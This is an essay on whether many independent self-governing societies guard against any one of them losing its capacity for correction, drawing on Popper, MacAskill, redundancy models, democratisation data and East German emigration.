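# Many independent societies as a safeguard when one loses its capacity for correction

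## How can a society lose its capacity for correction, and how could other societies help?

A society's capacity for correction is its ability to notice its errors, criticise them openly, and change its policies, rulers and institutions in response. The loss of this capacity is called closure. For example, if a ruling party jails its critics, cancels elections and fills the courts with loyalists, even people who see what is going wrong have no ordinary way to fix it. One proposed safeguard is to have many independent polities, which are self-governing political communities such as states, members of federations, or settlements with their own governments. If one closes, others may stay open, and people in the closed one can flee to them, compare their lives with life there, or get help from them. The idea has roots in political philosophy and in economists' work on competition between governments.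 It also interests writers on the very long-term future, who worry about a closure that is worldwide and permanent.

### What correction consists of

Karl Popper gave the classic account in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the tribal or closed society, where institutions "can never become objects of critical consideration" (quoted in Franklin 2018), with an open society that "sets free the critical powers of man".

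Popper thought that philosophers since Plato had wasted their effort on the question of who should rule. He asked instead how institutions could keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, and concluded that rulers must be removable. His essay *On the Theory of Democracy* (Der Spiegel, 1987) divides states into those where people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those where they can't. He considered elections the best method, but also accepted a vote in parliament. The threat of removal also gives a government a strong incentive to keep people content. Popper preferred two-party systems to proportional representation partly because a party that loses disastrously usually changes a good deal, whereas the leading party in a coalition can lose votes and stay in government.

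Removing a government helps only if its successor can do better. For this, Popper recommended what he called piecemeal social engineering, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains at length. Reformers change one institution at a time, aim at a concrete problem such as unemployment or violence, watch what happens, and adjust. Drawing on scientific method, he argued that a government that remakes all of society to a blueprint changes so many things at once that nobody can trace an effect to its cause, and the planners end up improvising anyway.

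Both removal and reform depend on people being free to say that something has gone wrong. Authoritarian governments suppress public criticism, which deprives their own planners of feedback. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Soviet collectivisation of agriculture, in which production dropped steeply and some 10 million people died under a leadership that ruthlessly suppressed criticism of its programmes. Gladish, in *The Society Most Conducive to Problem Solving*, uses Bryan Magee's summary of Popper to describe how correction works. People make rival proposals, others criticise them, and the criticism can lead to real change. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a regime can permit a fair amount of complaint and ignore all of it.

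A hypothetical case shows how closing a society disables each part of its capacity for correction. Suppose an island republic subsidises irrigation, and farmers pump so much groundwater that seawater starts seeping into the wells. While the republic is open, a newspaper prints salt readings, one district tries a cap on pumping, and its wells recover a little. At the next election, voters remove the minister who had called the readings a hoax, and the new government extends the cap. Now suppose instead that the governing party, embarrassed, makes it a crime to publish salt readings. Farmers can still taste the salt in their own wells but can't find out whether the whole coast has the same problem. The party then takes away the districts' power to set local rules, in the name of a single national water plan, so nobody can run the trial that would show whether a cap works. Finally, it bars the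 main opposition from standing for election. The islanders are left with the original pumping policy and without any of the means they had of changing it.

Closure differs from ordinary bad policy, because open societies also make terrible mistakes. The citizens of democratic Athens backed ill-advised military campaigns and later voted to execute Socrates, but Athens remained a democracy and could in principle reconsider both decisions. Closure also differs from collapse, in which no government can carry out any policy. Nobody can count on a closed society to collapse by itself. Sparta, Popper's model of a closed society, censored its citizens, limited their contact with foreigners by law, and became a dominant military power in Greece.

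Many real cases don't fit neatly into either of Popper's two kinds of state. The islanders pass through a stage when the press is no longer free but the opposition could still win. It seems better to treat closure as a matter of degree, and to call a society closed once people inside it cannot repair serious errors without a revolt, a coup or outside help.

### When a polity counts as independent

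Counting countries overstates how many independent societies the world has. In 1945 Ukraine and Byelorussia took founding seats at the United Nations beside the Soviet Union, though Moscow governed all three. Taiwan has no seat, but it has its own army, taxes, press and elections. The safeguard depends on whether each society could stay open if its neighbour or patron closed.

A society's independence depends first on force. In 1968 the leaders of Czechoslovakia loosened censorship and began political reforms, and Soviet-led troops invaded and ended them. A society therefore needs its own arms, or allies who would not all turn on it together. It also needs revenue that no single outsider can cut off, because a government living on one patron's subsidy will hesitate to shelter that patron's dissidents. Its people need sources of information that a foreign government can't censor or switch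 off. And it has to select its own leaders, by whatever method, without needing a foreign government to approve the candidates.

Few polities are fully independent. A member of a federation usually picks its own leaders and raises some of its own taxes but has little or no army, so it is only partly independent. Independent polities are also not always open. North Korea's rulers command their own army and choose their own successors, but the country is closed. The safeguard requires independent polities, at least some of which are open.

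### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the case for plurality comes down to four premises.

1. Any polity may close, however good its institutions.
2. Polities that are independent of one another will not all close at once.
3. Open polities can survive beside closed ones, without falling to conquest or turning into copies of them.
4. Open polities act on closed ones, through refuge, comparison, competition and intervention, and sometimes this reopens them.

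Popper would probably have agreed that a democracy can lose its capacity for correction from within. Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010), a blog post that reproduces seven of his principles, includes the advice that anyone designing democratic institutions must assume antidemocratic tendencies among the ruled as well as the rulers. If the parties stop putting the preservation of democracy first, those tendencies may bring it down. He thought they were permanent because freedom and personal responsibility leave many people isolated and anxious, which he called the strain of civilization. A society can also lose its capacity for correction through revolution. Popper expected the surviving leaders of a workers' revolution to become a new ruling class, use the revolutionary ideology to disguise this, and exploit fear of counter-revolution to stay in power.

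The second premise is about how correlated societies' failures are. Two societies with separate armies and treasuries may still lose their capacity for correction in the same decade because the same depression, war or ideology hits both.

The third premise faces an argument that Popper reported and wanted to resist, that a democracy can fight totalitarianism only by copying its methods and so becomes totalitarian itself. He replied that no social science can support such sweeping prophecies. His reply rebuts the claim that this outcome is inevitable but leaves open how likely it is, and a defender of the third premise needs it to be fairly unlikely.

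The fourth premise combines several mechanisms that work quite differently. Refuge is a form of exit, which means leaving a polity, or moving one's money or work out of it, instead of trying to change it. The alternative is voice, which means trying to change it from inside by protest, argument, organisation or voting. The economist Albert Hirschman, who introduced both terms, saw that exit can weaken voice as well as support it. Whatever effect exit has on the regime, it at least saves the people who manage to leave.

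Other societies give people who stay in a closed one something to compare it with. People who can see that a neighbour has solved a problem are harder to persuade that the problem is insoluble, and the economist Bryan Caplan has argued that totalitarian rule would last longer without freer societies for comparison. But comparison requires accurate news, and news from closed societies is poor. When Popper wrote *The Open Society*, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal reform, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in part because the wider world did not yet know how bad things were. If Popper could misjudge the largest closed society of his day, ordinary observers can also think such societies are better or worse than they are.

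Competition between societies does not always penalise rulers who silence critics. Such rulers should fall behind in science, production and eventually war, but Sparta defeated Athens despite contributing nothing of note to the arts and sciences. Intervention through arms, sanctions or support for an opposition has an equally mixed record, and an outside power strong enough to open a society to criticism can also suppress criticism there. Sparta's victory in 404 BCE ended Athenian democracy, which the Athenians re-established in 403 after the occupiers left.

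The first three premises support only the survival claim, that with many polities the capacity for correction is likely to last in at least one. The stronger restoration claim, that polities which stay open help reopen those that have closed, also needs the fourth. Someone could accept the survival claim but reject the restoration claim, and expect a few open polities to carry on indefinitely beside closed ones whose people never get out. The survival claim depends on how often polities close, whether they tend to close together, and how often closed ones conquer open ones. The restoration claim needs evidence that outside action caused change inside, which is much harder to get because a regime that reopens after sanctions or mass emigration might have reopened anyway.

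The two claims are linked over long periods, though. If closed polities never reopen, and nobody founds new open ones, the number of open polities can only fall. Having many open polities might be enough for survival over a century, but survival over ten thousand years probably requires some closed polities to reopen, whether through change from inside or help from outside.

Neither claim applies under a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its supremacy. Bostrom has also argued that a singleton might avert dangers that rival states cannot. But if a singleton lost its capacity for correction, the result could be lock-in, an event after which some feature of the future, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely to change.

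### Improvement without a final goal

Most people have reason to dislike a society losing its capacity for correction. The loss is a special problem for those who want society to keep improving but don't claim to know what the best society would be, because they have no plan to follow instead.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued for a "morally exploratory world", one that keeps its options open so that moral views can go on improving. He warns against value lock-in, an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time, according to his definition as quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. A world government or a dominant artificial intelligence executing fixed rules could cause it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said he worries about lock-in because, if the Nazis had won the war, people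 today would be congratulating themselves on how much moral progress that victory had brought. He concludes that nobody should lock in present Western values either.

The abolition of slavery, MacAskill's main example of moral progress, also shows a gap in Popper's test. Voters can peacefully dismiss a government without correcting an error that nearly all of them share, and enslaved people had no vote. According to Reason, the movement against slavery began with religious dissenters in the 18th century. To correct such errors, a society needs room for people whom the majority finds peculiar. MacAskill therefore wants free speech, fairly free migration so that people can "vote with their feet", and charter cities, which have their own laws and are founded to try out different social arrangements.

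Critics have singled out the charter cities. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) objects to using places where people live as laboratories. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) points out that the one political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's cities in China. That example fits the argument from plurality poorly. Beijing created those zones, kept the army and decided who ran them, so they added variety in economic policy but almost no independence. If China's leaders had changed their minds, the zones could not have resisted. A later post in the same series, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, argues more generally that anyone who fears rigidity should study the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse, and that MacAskill shows little interest in them.

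MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) is about what to aim for if AI comes to far exceed the best humans in every domain. He uses "viatopia" for a society that has not reached the best future, and may not know what it would be, but is "on track" for something close to it. He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an end-state in advance and has a bad record, and with Popper's piecemeal engineering, which he thinks gives no way to choose among many huge problems arriving at once. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes preserving a wide range of possible futures, helping people reflect on their values, and structuring debate so that better arguments win over time. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a version of the essay with footnotes, adds that a society counts as a viatopia if its expected value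 is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

Having many polities is not on the list, but it appears in a footnote as one form viatopia might take. There MacAskill groups his morally exploratory world with Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" of many communities that anyone may leave and none may impose on another. The core idea in MacAskill's version is that free individual choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. This is a stronger claim than the restoration claim, since open polities might reopen closed ones without the best of them prevailing. Simon, a commenter on the essay, proposed deliberately keeping civilisations diverse, but added that someone would have to make success in the contest track welfare. Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that people agree enough on which arguments are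 better for the better ones to win. A third, David Mathers, pointed out that the essay doesn't discuss concentrated power. MacAskill's longer series, Forethought's *Better Futures*, does discuss it, and the part on keeping options open begins with preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested going further, to a viatopia "all the way down" that never settles how society ought to live and always stays able to improve. On that view, the capacity for correction is the one thing a society must get right, which raises the question of how firmly to entrench it. MacAskill wants viatopian structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. In a passage of his 2022 book quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is coming either way, we should push for open-minded, exploratory values.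 Popper had earlier reached a similar conclusion about constitutions. One of his principles, which Club Troppo reproduces, is that a democratic constitution should rule out only one type of change, the type that would endanger its democratic character. Within a single polity, that rule works only if courts, officials and soldiers enforce it. The case for having other polities is that they might still be open if those people fail.

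## How much safety does having many societies add?

The chance that another society is still open when one closes depends on how many societies there are and whether they tend to close at the same time. Engineers face the same problem when they decide how many spare systems an aircraft needs, and the political scientist Martin Landau applied their reasoning to government. His article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the plane. Landau argued that duplication can make an organisation dependable, as it does an airliner, whereas administrative reformers of the time tended to regard overlapping agencies as waste.

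Landau relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system with enough redundancy can be more reliable than any of its parts. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a post about military procurement on the blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Landau's explanation of why this can be affordable: each added spare divides the risk of failure by some factor. Landau also thought that duplication helps people find errors. The same blog's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as saying that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error. A pilot with a single altimeter has no easy way to tell that it is wrong, and people in a world with a single society would have similar difficulty detecting its errors.

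Landau later applied the argument to overlapping state and national governments in *Federalism, Redundancy and System Reliability* (1973). The argument holds only if the duplicated parts fail independently. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared dependence makes several supposedly independent units fail together. Societies can fail together in this way if they share a creditor, a military protector, an ideology or, in future, the same few AI models.

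### One shock that closes everyone

In the simplest case, each polity has the same probability p of closing over some period, say a century, independently of the others. The chance that all n of them close is then pⁿ. If p = 0.2, that chance is one in five for a single polity, 0.008 for three, and about one in ten million for ten. The world has about 195 states, so on these assumptions the risk of universal closure would be negligible.

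Now add a shared shock, such as a world war with one victor, which has probability c of happening in the century and closes every polity if it does. If it doesn't happen, the polities take their separate chances as before. The risk that all of them close becomes

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.02, the risk of losing everything is 0.216 with one polity, 0.028 with three and 0.020 with ten. Going from one polity to three removes most of the risk. Adding more soon makes almost no difference, because the risk can't fall below c, even with a thousand polities.

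Getting more safety than that requires making the shock less likely or limiting its reach. Halving c halves the risk for a world of ten polities. Having one polity that the shock can't reach, perhaps because it is remote or grows its own food, would help even more. That polity might still close for its own reasons, with probability 0.2, so the risk for the world would fall from 0.020 to 0.004. Adding a hundred polities within the shock's reach would reduce the risk far less.

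Much also depends on the assumption that the shock is certain to close every polity. If it instead raised each polity's chance of closing from 0.2 to 0.6, and those chances were still independent, the probability that all ten would close would be about one in 8,000, and adding more polities would keep lowering it. A depression plausibly works this way, since it makes demagogues more popular everywhere but doesn't install them. A conqueror strong enough to occupy every country is closer to the original assumption.

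Another way to allow for correlation is to ask how many independent polities the existing ones are worth. If the average correlation between any two polities' fates is r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always close together, then the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 195 states and r = 0.2, the effective number of independent states is 195/39.8, or about five. The share of states that are closed would vary from one century to another as much as it would with only five independent states. However many states exist, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which here is also five.

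The effective number is only a heuristic, and it can badly mislead anyone who uses it to estimate the risk of universal closure. Suppose the 195 states form five independent blocs of 39, and the members of each bloc always close together, with a 0.2 chance of closing. The average correlation is just under 0.2, the effective number is five, and the chance that every state closes is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. Now suppose that there are no blocs, but in one century out of five every state copies the same great power, which has a 0.2 chance of closing. In the other centuries each state closes or stays open independently. The average correlation is again 0.2 and the effective number is about five, but the chance that every state closes is 0.04, more than a hundred times higher. The risk of universal closure depends on how the states behave in the worst centuries, which an average over all centuries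 doesn't show.

These calculations also treat p as fixed, though governments respond to one another. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticized earlier work on duplicated agencies for ignoring strategy, including competition and collective action problems, in which each party leaves a shared task to the others. Similarly, if fifty countries could shelter a neighbour's dissidents, each has an excuse to leave it to the rest. More armed states may also mean more wars, which none of these formulas include.

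### When closed polities can reopen

The formulas so far cover a single period. Over longer stretches, closed polities may open again, as Spain and Portugal did in the 1970s. In a simple model of the restoration claim, open polities close at a rate a, and closed ones reopen at a rate of b times the share of the other polities that are open. A closed polity therefore tends to reopen sooner when more of the others are open, and if every polity is closed, none ever reopens. Epidemiologists use the same model for an infection that people can catch repeatedly. Openness corresponds to the infection here, so the desired outcome is that it persists.

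Let s be the share of polities that are open. Openings happen at a rate proportional to bs(1 − s), because each requires an open polity to influence a closed one. Closings happen at a rate proportional to as. The two rates balance when s = 1 − a/b. If an open polity closes on average once a century and b is twice a, they balance when half of polities are open. The share then tends to rise when it is below half and fall when it is above.

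If b is no greater than a, no such balance exists above zero, and openness dies out. The table gives the expected number of years until every polity is closed. In every case, all polities start open, and each open polity closes on average once a century.

| | 10 polities | 20 polities | 100 polities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed polities never reopen (b = 0) | 290 | 360 | 520 |
| b is half of a | 380 | 490 | 780 |
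| b is twice a | 1,800 | 9,800 | about 20 billion |

In the first two rows, having ten times as many polities at most roughly doubles the time until all of them are closed. In the last row, that time grows exponentially with the number of polities. They all close only if bad luck repeatedly overcomes their tendency to recover, and each extra polity lengthens the run of bad luck needed. So over thousands of years, the number of polities matters enormously if open ones reopen closed ones fast enough, but very little otherwise.

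The 20-billion-year figure is not very reassuring, because the model has no shared shocks. If a shock had a 2% chance per century of closing every polity at once, the expected wait could not exceed about 5,000 years, however many polities there were. Milder shared changes also matter. If a and b rise and fall for all polities at once, making whole centuries good or bad for openness, the wait grows far more slowly with n than one would expect from the last row.

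All these models are illustrations, and nobody has measured p, c, a or b for real societies. The reopening model also lets every polity influence every other equally, so Bolivia affects Mongolia as much as it affects Peru. The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a world with no open polities stays closed for ever. The first open societies had no open neighbours to help them, and if that can happen again, universal closure need not be permanent. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that closed polities have no influence on open ones.

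### How closely real closures cluster

Countries change regimes together in what political scientists call waves of democratisation and autocratisation, periods in which many countries move towards democracy or away from it. In *From Shocks to Waves*, Seva Gunitsky (2014) argued that the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism followed "hegemonic shocks", abrupt shifts of power among the leading states. His statistical tests supported the connection even after he controlled for domestic conditions and for other ways regimes spread between countries.

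His book *Aftershocks* (2017) covers four such shocks: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Soviet collapse. He describes three ways these shocks change other countries' regimes. A victor can impose its own system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. It can also use trade and aid to make its system attractive, which a declining power can no longer do. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, many African dictators lost its support and their hold on power weakened. Finally, people imitate whichever system seems to have won. Germany's recovery in the 1930s gave fascism prestige abroad when many blamed the Depression on the American system.

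If Gunitsky is right, common causes are a regular part of international politics, and whether a shock opens or closes societies depends heavily on which power emerges stronger. After a democratic power wins, even countries with no history of democracy and deep internal conflicts come under pressure to democratise. Gunitsky calls this "democratic overstretch" and compares it to a stock market bubble. When the pressure fades, many of these countries become less democratic again, and they tend to do so around the same time.

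None of the four shocks closed every society. Britain, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland still had elected parliaments after Germany had overrun most of Europe. In May 1940 a House of Commons debate led to the British prime minister's resignation, which would have met Popper's test for a removable government. But four cases are very few for estimating c. If each shock had carried a one-in-six chance of closing every society, there would still have been about an even chance that none of the four did. Oceans, mountains and German strategic choices also did much to protect the societies that survived, and the number of countries doesn't measure those factors.

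Gunitsky's reviewers have questioned what counts as a shock. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), David Edelstein points out that domestic reform can result from a shock but can also cause one, as the Soviet Union's internal decay did. He also asks how anyone would recognise a shock before it was over. Kyle Lascurettes accepts the two world wars as clear cases but finds the Depression and the end of the Cold War more ambiguous. Germany never overtook the United States in power during the 1930s, so fascism must have spread partly because it looked successful. If so, a closed society that looked successful for long enough might win imitators across the world without defeating anybody.

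But a shared shock doesn't affect every country equally. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, a study in economic history, found that the Depression's political effects depended on whether a country had been democratic before 1914 and whether it had lost the First World War. This fits the version of the static model in which a shock raises each polity's chance of closing but leaves some much less likely to close than others. The finding also suggests that a few long-established democracies may protect the world better than many new ones. If polities fail independently, one with a 1% chance of closing adds nearly as much safety as three with a 20% chance each.

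### Whether neighbours pull each other open or closed

Regimes may also spread from one country to the next without any global shock. This is hard to establish, because neighbours often resemble each other for other reasons, such as similar levels of income. In *Diffusion Is No Illusion*, Brinks and Coppedge (2006) tried to separate diffusion from these other causes, using data on almost every country from 1972 to 1996. They scored each country on a 13-point scale built from Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. They then tested whether the gap between a country's score and the average of its bordering countries predicted change in the following year. They modelled whether a country changes its regime separately from the direction and size of any change, and controlled for income, region, presidential government and the worldwide trend.

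They found that countries tended to move towards their neighbours' average level of democracy and to follow the worldwide trend, and that those in the American sphere of influence became more democratic. Pressure from neighbours was not enough to start a change on its own. Something at home, such as an economic crisis or the death of a ruler, had to make the country ready to change, and the neighbours then influenced the direction of the change.

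Brinks and Coppedge provide the closest evidence for the reopening model, but it supports only half of the model. They found that countries converged on their neighbours' average, whether or not that average was democratic. In the 1970s one Latin American democracy after another fell to military coups whose leaders shared an ideology of national security. The model can include the influence of closed polities by adding d times the share of polities that are closed to the rate at which each open polity closes. The condition for openness to last then becomes b − d > a. If open and closed polities influence each other equally strongly, b and d cancel out, and having many open polities gives no protection beyond the time they take to close one by one.

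The restoration claim therefore holds only if open societies spread openness better than closed ones spread closure. There was some sign of this in the years Brinks and Coppedge studied, when countries under American influence became more democratic than their peers. But those years include the Soviet collapse and the largest wave of democratisation on record, so they probably overstate open societies' advantage. Gunitsky (2018), in *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective*, sorts thirteen waves over more than two centuries partly by whether they came from shifts among great powers or from links between countries. Both kinds have occurred, so a realistic model would need to include both shared shocks and contagion.

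### What the counts of autocratising countries measure

The most recent figures come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries as autocratising in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005 and a record 50 in 2021. The number of democratising countries fell from a peak of 73 in 1992 to 18 in 2025. Such large swings would be unlikely if countries changed independently. If each of the 179 countries in the data had a separate one-in-six chance of being in decline in a given year, the count would nearly always be between 20 and 40. The counts don't show whether shocks, imitation or similar domestic problems caused the swings.

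Autocratising is a much weaker condition than closure. A country qualifies when small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. The United States and the United Kingdom are on the current list, though voters in both can still dismiss a government. Brazil and Poland were on it until voters replaced the governments responsible, and Nord and colleagues now count both as democratising. Of the 44 autocratising countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and only 13 of those still are. A country can also leave the list because its rulers have finished autocratising it, as happened in Russia and Türkiye, so the small drop in the number of listed countries since 2021 isn't necessarily an improvement.

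The size of the decline depends on whether one weights countries equally, by population or by economic output. By Nord and colleagues' measure, the average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995, but the level of democracy for the average person is back to that of 1978, mainly because several very populous countries have declined. The survival claim is about polities, so Denmark counts as much as India. The restoration claim gives more reason to weight countries by population or wealth, since a large open country can do more for people elsewhere. Since 2019, democracy weighted by economic output has been at its lowest level in over 50 years.

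Some political scientists doubt that the decline is as large as these ratings suggest. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show little worldwide decline over the past decade, and that experts may instead have become more pessimistic. This is a serious objection to any index built on judgement. But incumbents can keep losing some elections while the means of correction weaken in other ways, and election results would be slow to reflect media censorship, the most common tactic, which Nord and colleagues found in 32 of the 44 countries. The counts also change as new data arrive. V-Dem adopted a more cautious method in 2024, so its earlier reports are hard to compare with later ones, and it has since revised the figure for 2021 upwards.

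Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, considers the present wave of autocratisation worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. However, according to the analysis site Re: Russia, he also says it is moving much more slowly than twentieth-century autocratisation and usually doesn't become as consolidated or violent. This is important for the capacity for correction, because the rulers of a half-consolidated autocracy may still lose an election.

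At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, so by this rough standard a little under half of countries were open. In the reopening model, a falling share of open polities doesn't imply that a exceeds b. The share may have overshot its balance after the burst of openings in the 1990s and now be settling back towards it, in which case it should level off. If a does exceed b, closings outpace what open societies can reverse, and the share will keep falling. The two paths look alike in their early decades, and the counts since the 1990s cover only about 30 years.

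## Does the freedom to leave make governments correct themselves?

The reopening model assumes that open societies influence closed ones. They can do this most directly by taking in people who want to leave. A government that loses taxpayers, doctors and soldiers to its neighbours has a reason to find out why they are leaving. It may then treat people better, but it may also stop them from leaving, or be glad to see its critics go.

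### Choosing a government by moving

People can enjoy parks and policing whether or not they admit to wanting them, so they have an incentive to understate what they would pay. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, the economist Charles Tiebout (1956) pointed out that people still reveal which local services they want when they choose where to live. Parents move to a suburb with high taxes and good schools, while a golfer prefers a town with a municipal course. The more communities there are, and the more they differ, the closer each person can get to what they want.

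Tiebout's model assumes that people move freely to whichever community suits them, know what each one offers, have many to choose from, and live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they live. It also assumes that no community's services help or harm its neighbours, and that some fixed resource gives each community an ideal size. In the model, communities below this size recruit residents, while those above it try to shed them. In Tiebout's example, a town has 600 yards of beach and its 13,000 residents need 500, so the town can't double its population and latecomers have to settle for their second choice.

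Tiebout knew that people are neither perfectly mobile nor perfectly informed, and he treated moving costs as what people pay to show which community they prefer. If lifeguards win a pay rise, a resident who never swims will put up with the extra tax unless moving costs less. Moving between suburbs means hiring a van and losing some friends, while moving between countries can also mean giving up one's language and profession and getting a visa.

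Another limit is that no government in the model ever corrects itself, because each community's taxes and services are fixed. Local governments are "adopted by" the economic system if they attract enough people, but they don't "adapt to" what residents want. A badly run town loses its residents without changing its policies. Tiebout says in a footnote that a city manager whose costs exceed those of similar towns will lose his job, because other towns' costs are public and easy to compare. But in that case residents can correct the error by comparing and complaining, without anyone moving.

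Towns might respond to the threat of departures even if few people follow local policy. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of over 500 households, argues that a minority of informed movers who compare towns can create competitive pressure that benefits everyone. This works best where a town has to offer all its residents the same services. A dictatorship, by contrast, can pay its surgeons and pilots enough to keep them without improving conditions for anyone else.

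The legal scholar Ilya Somin applies the idea to countries as well as towns, and calls it foot voting. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that it is in some ways a better way to make political choices than the ballot box. A single voter almost never changes the result of an election, so most people have little reason to study policy, but people deciding where to live have a strong reason to do so because they will get the government they choose. Somin adds that states competing for workers and investment have an incentive to adopt better policies and can learn from each other's successes.

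Somin's argument is strongest about the people who move, because leaving lets them decide their own future. Millions have escaped oppressive governments this way, including the Black Americans who left the South in the Great Migration. The argument is weaker about the places they leave, because the governments there may not know or care why they went.

### When the best critics leave first

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of a puzzle about why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though lorries were taking their customers. Hirschman suggested that competition had made the railways worse instead of forcing them to improve. The state covered their losses, so losing revenue did them little harm, and the customers who switched to lorries were those who would otherwise have complained the most. State schools can deteriorate in the same way if the parents who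 care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools.

Hirschman thought the option of exit could also help, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. He thought loyalty, meaning attachment to an organisation, helps by delaying people's departure long enough for them to try voice first. But where leaving is very easy, people may never learn to organise. He also noticed that rulers could exploit this. Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and neighbouring countries readily gave them asylum, an arrangement he called a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

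Hirschman left Germany as a young man after Hitler took power. Heins (2020), in *Can the Refugee Speak?*, quotes his later remark that most young Jews emigrated as he did and left a severely weakened community behind. Hirschman thought his own book might really have originated in repressed guilt about this, even though by then no one could use voice effectively, whether they left or stayed. His warning about exit applies mainly to societies that are still at least partly open, because critics who stay can do little to correct a government that has made all criticism useless or fatal.

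In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Hirschman considered the more hopeful possibility that nineteenth-century emigration made it easier for European governments to extend the vote, because so many potential troublemakers had sailed for America. Emigration left fewer critics at home, but rulers had less to fear from listening to those who remained.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's ideas into a game between a citizen and a government. Suppose the government takes something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax. The citizen can put up with it, for a payoff of 0. She can leave, for a payoff of E, or she can protest at a cost of c. If she protests, the government either gives the money back or ignores her, and if it ignores her she leaves whenever E is above 0. The government values her staying at L. By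 ignoring a citizen who will leave, it keeps 1 but loses L, so it gives in only if L is greater than 1. She prefers a successful protest to leaving straight away if 1 − c is greater than E. Protest therefore works when

L > 1 and 0 < E < 1 − c

Leaving has to be better than submitting, but not so attractive that people leave without complaining first. A government that foresees this won't raise the tax, so the most powerful citizens may never visibly protest or leave. The other condition, L > 1, fails when a government can do without its people because its income comes from oil, foreign aid or, one day, automated labour.

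A government that badly needs its citizens can also keep them by making E negative, an option the game leaves out. East Germany did this in 1961 by building the Berlin Wall.

### East Germany before the Wall fell

At least three million people moved from East to West Germany between the end of the Second World War and 1961, and most were young and well educated. The East German government banned emigration in 1952 and fenced the border, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin. In August 1961 the government closed that route with the Wall. Emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 people a year, and most permits went to pensioners and others whom the state considered a burden.

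The loss of so many workers frightened the East German government but did not make it more open. Closing the border in 1961 also did not produce the protest that a simple reading of Hirschman would predict. The country's one mass uprising, which Soviet troops crushed, came in June 1953, while the Berlin route was still open. For 28 years after the border closed, East Germans could not safely leave or complain, and most did neither.

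The authorities also used the few exits they allowed to get rid of opponents. Applicants for exit visas risked losing a job or a university place, so those who persisted had shown they were willing to defy the state. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, examined more than 500 randomly selected application files and found that officials were significantly more likely to let people leave if they had actively opposed the state.

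In 1983 East Germany was close to insolvency, and West Germany made easier emigration one of the conditions of two loans of about a billion marks each. First-time applications to emigrate rose from about 10,000 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and 74,000 people left that year. In the counties that lost the most people, recorded crime, including political crime, fell in 1985, which suggests that the state had removed some troublemakers. But by 1987 far more people in those counties were trying to cross the border illegally. Those who stayed had learned from their neighbours that defiance could earn a visa, and they had more relatives in the West to help them. An internal government report estimated that every permitted exit produced one or two new applicants.

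### How leaving and protesting combined in 1989

Hungary began dismantling the fence on its Austrian border in May 1989, and on 11 September it officially let East Germans cross. Tens of thousands left within weeks. Others climbed into the West German embassy in Prague and refused to leave until they could go west. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that this kind of exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under regimes like East Germany's. Emigration is usually a private decision, but the thousands of families camping in the embassy garden were also protesting in public.

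According to the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, people in Leipzig demonstrated on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, and turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November. Some in the early crowds chanted "We want out". Others replied "We're staying here". Activists later told Hirschman that this reply could also mean the government would not get rid of them. The Wall opened on 9 November. East Germans elected a new parliament in March 1990, and their state became part of West Germany in October.

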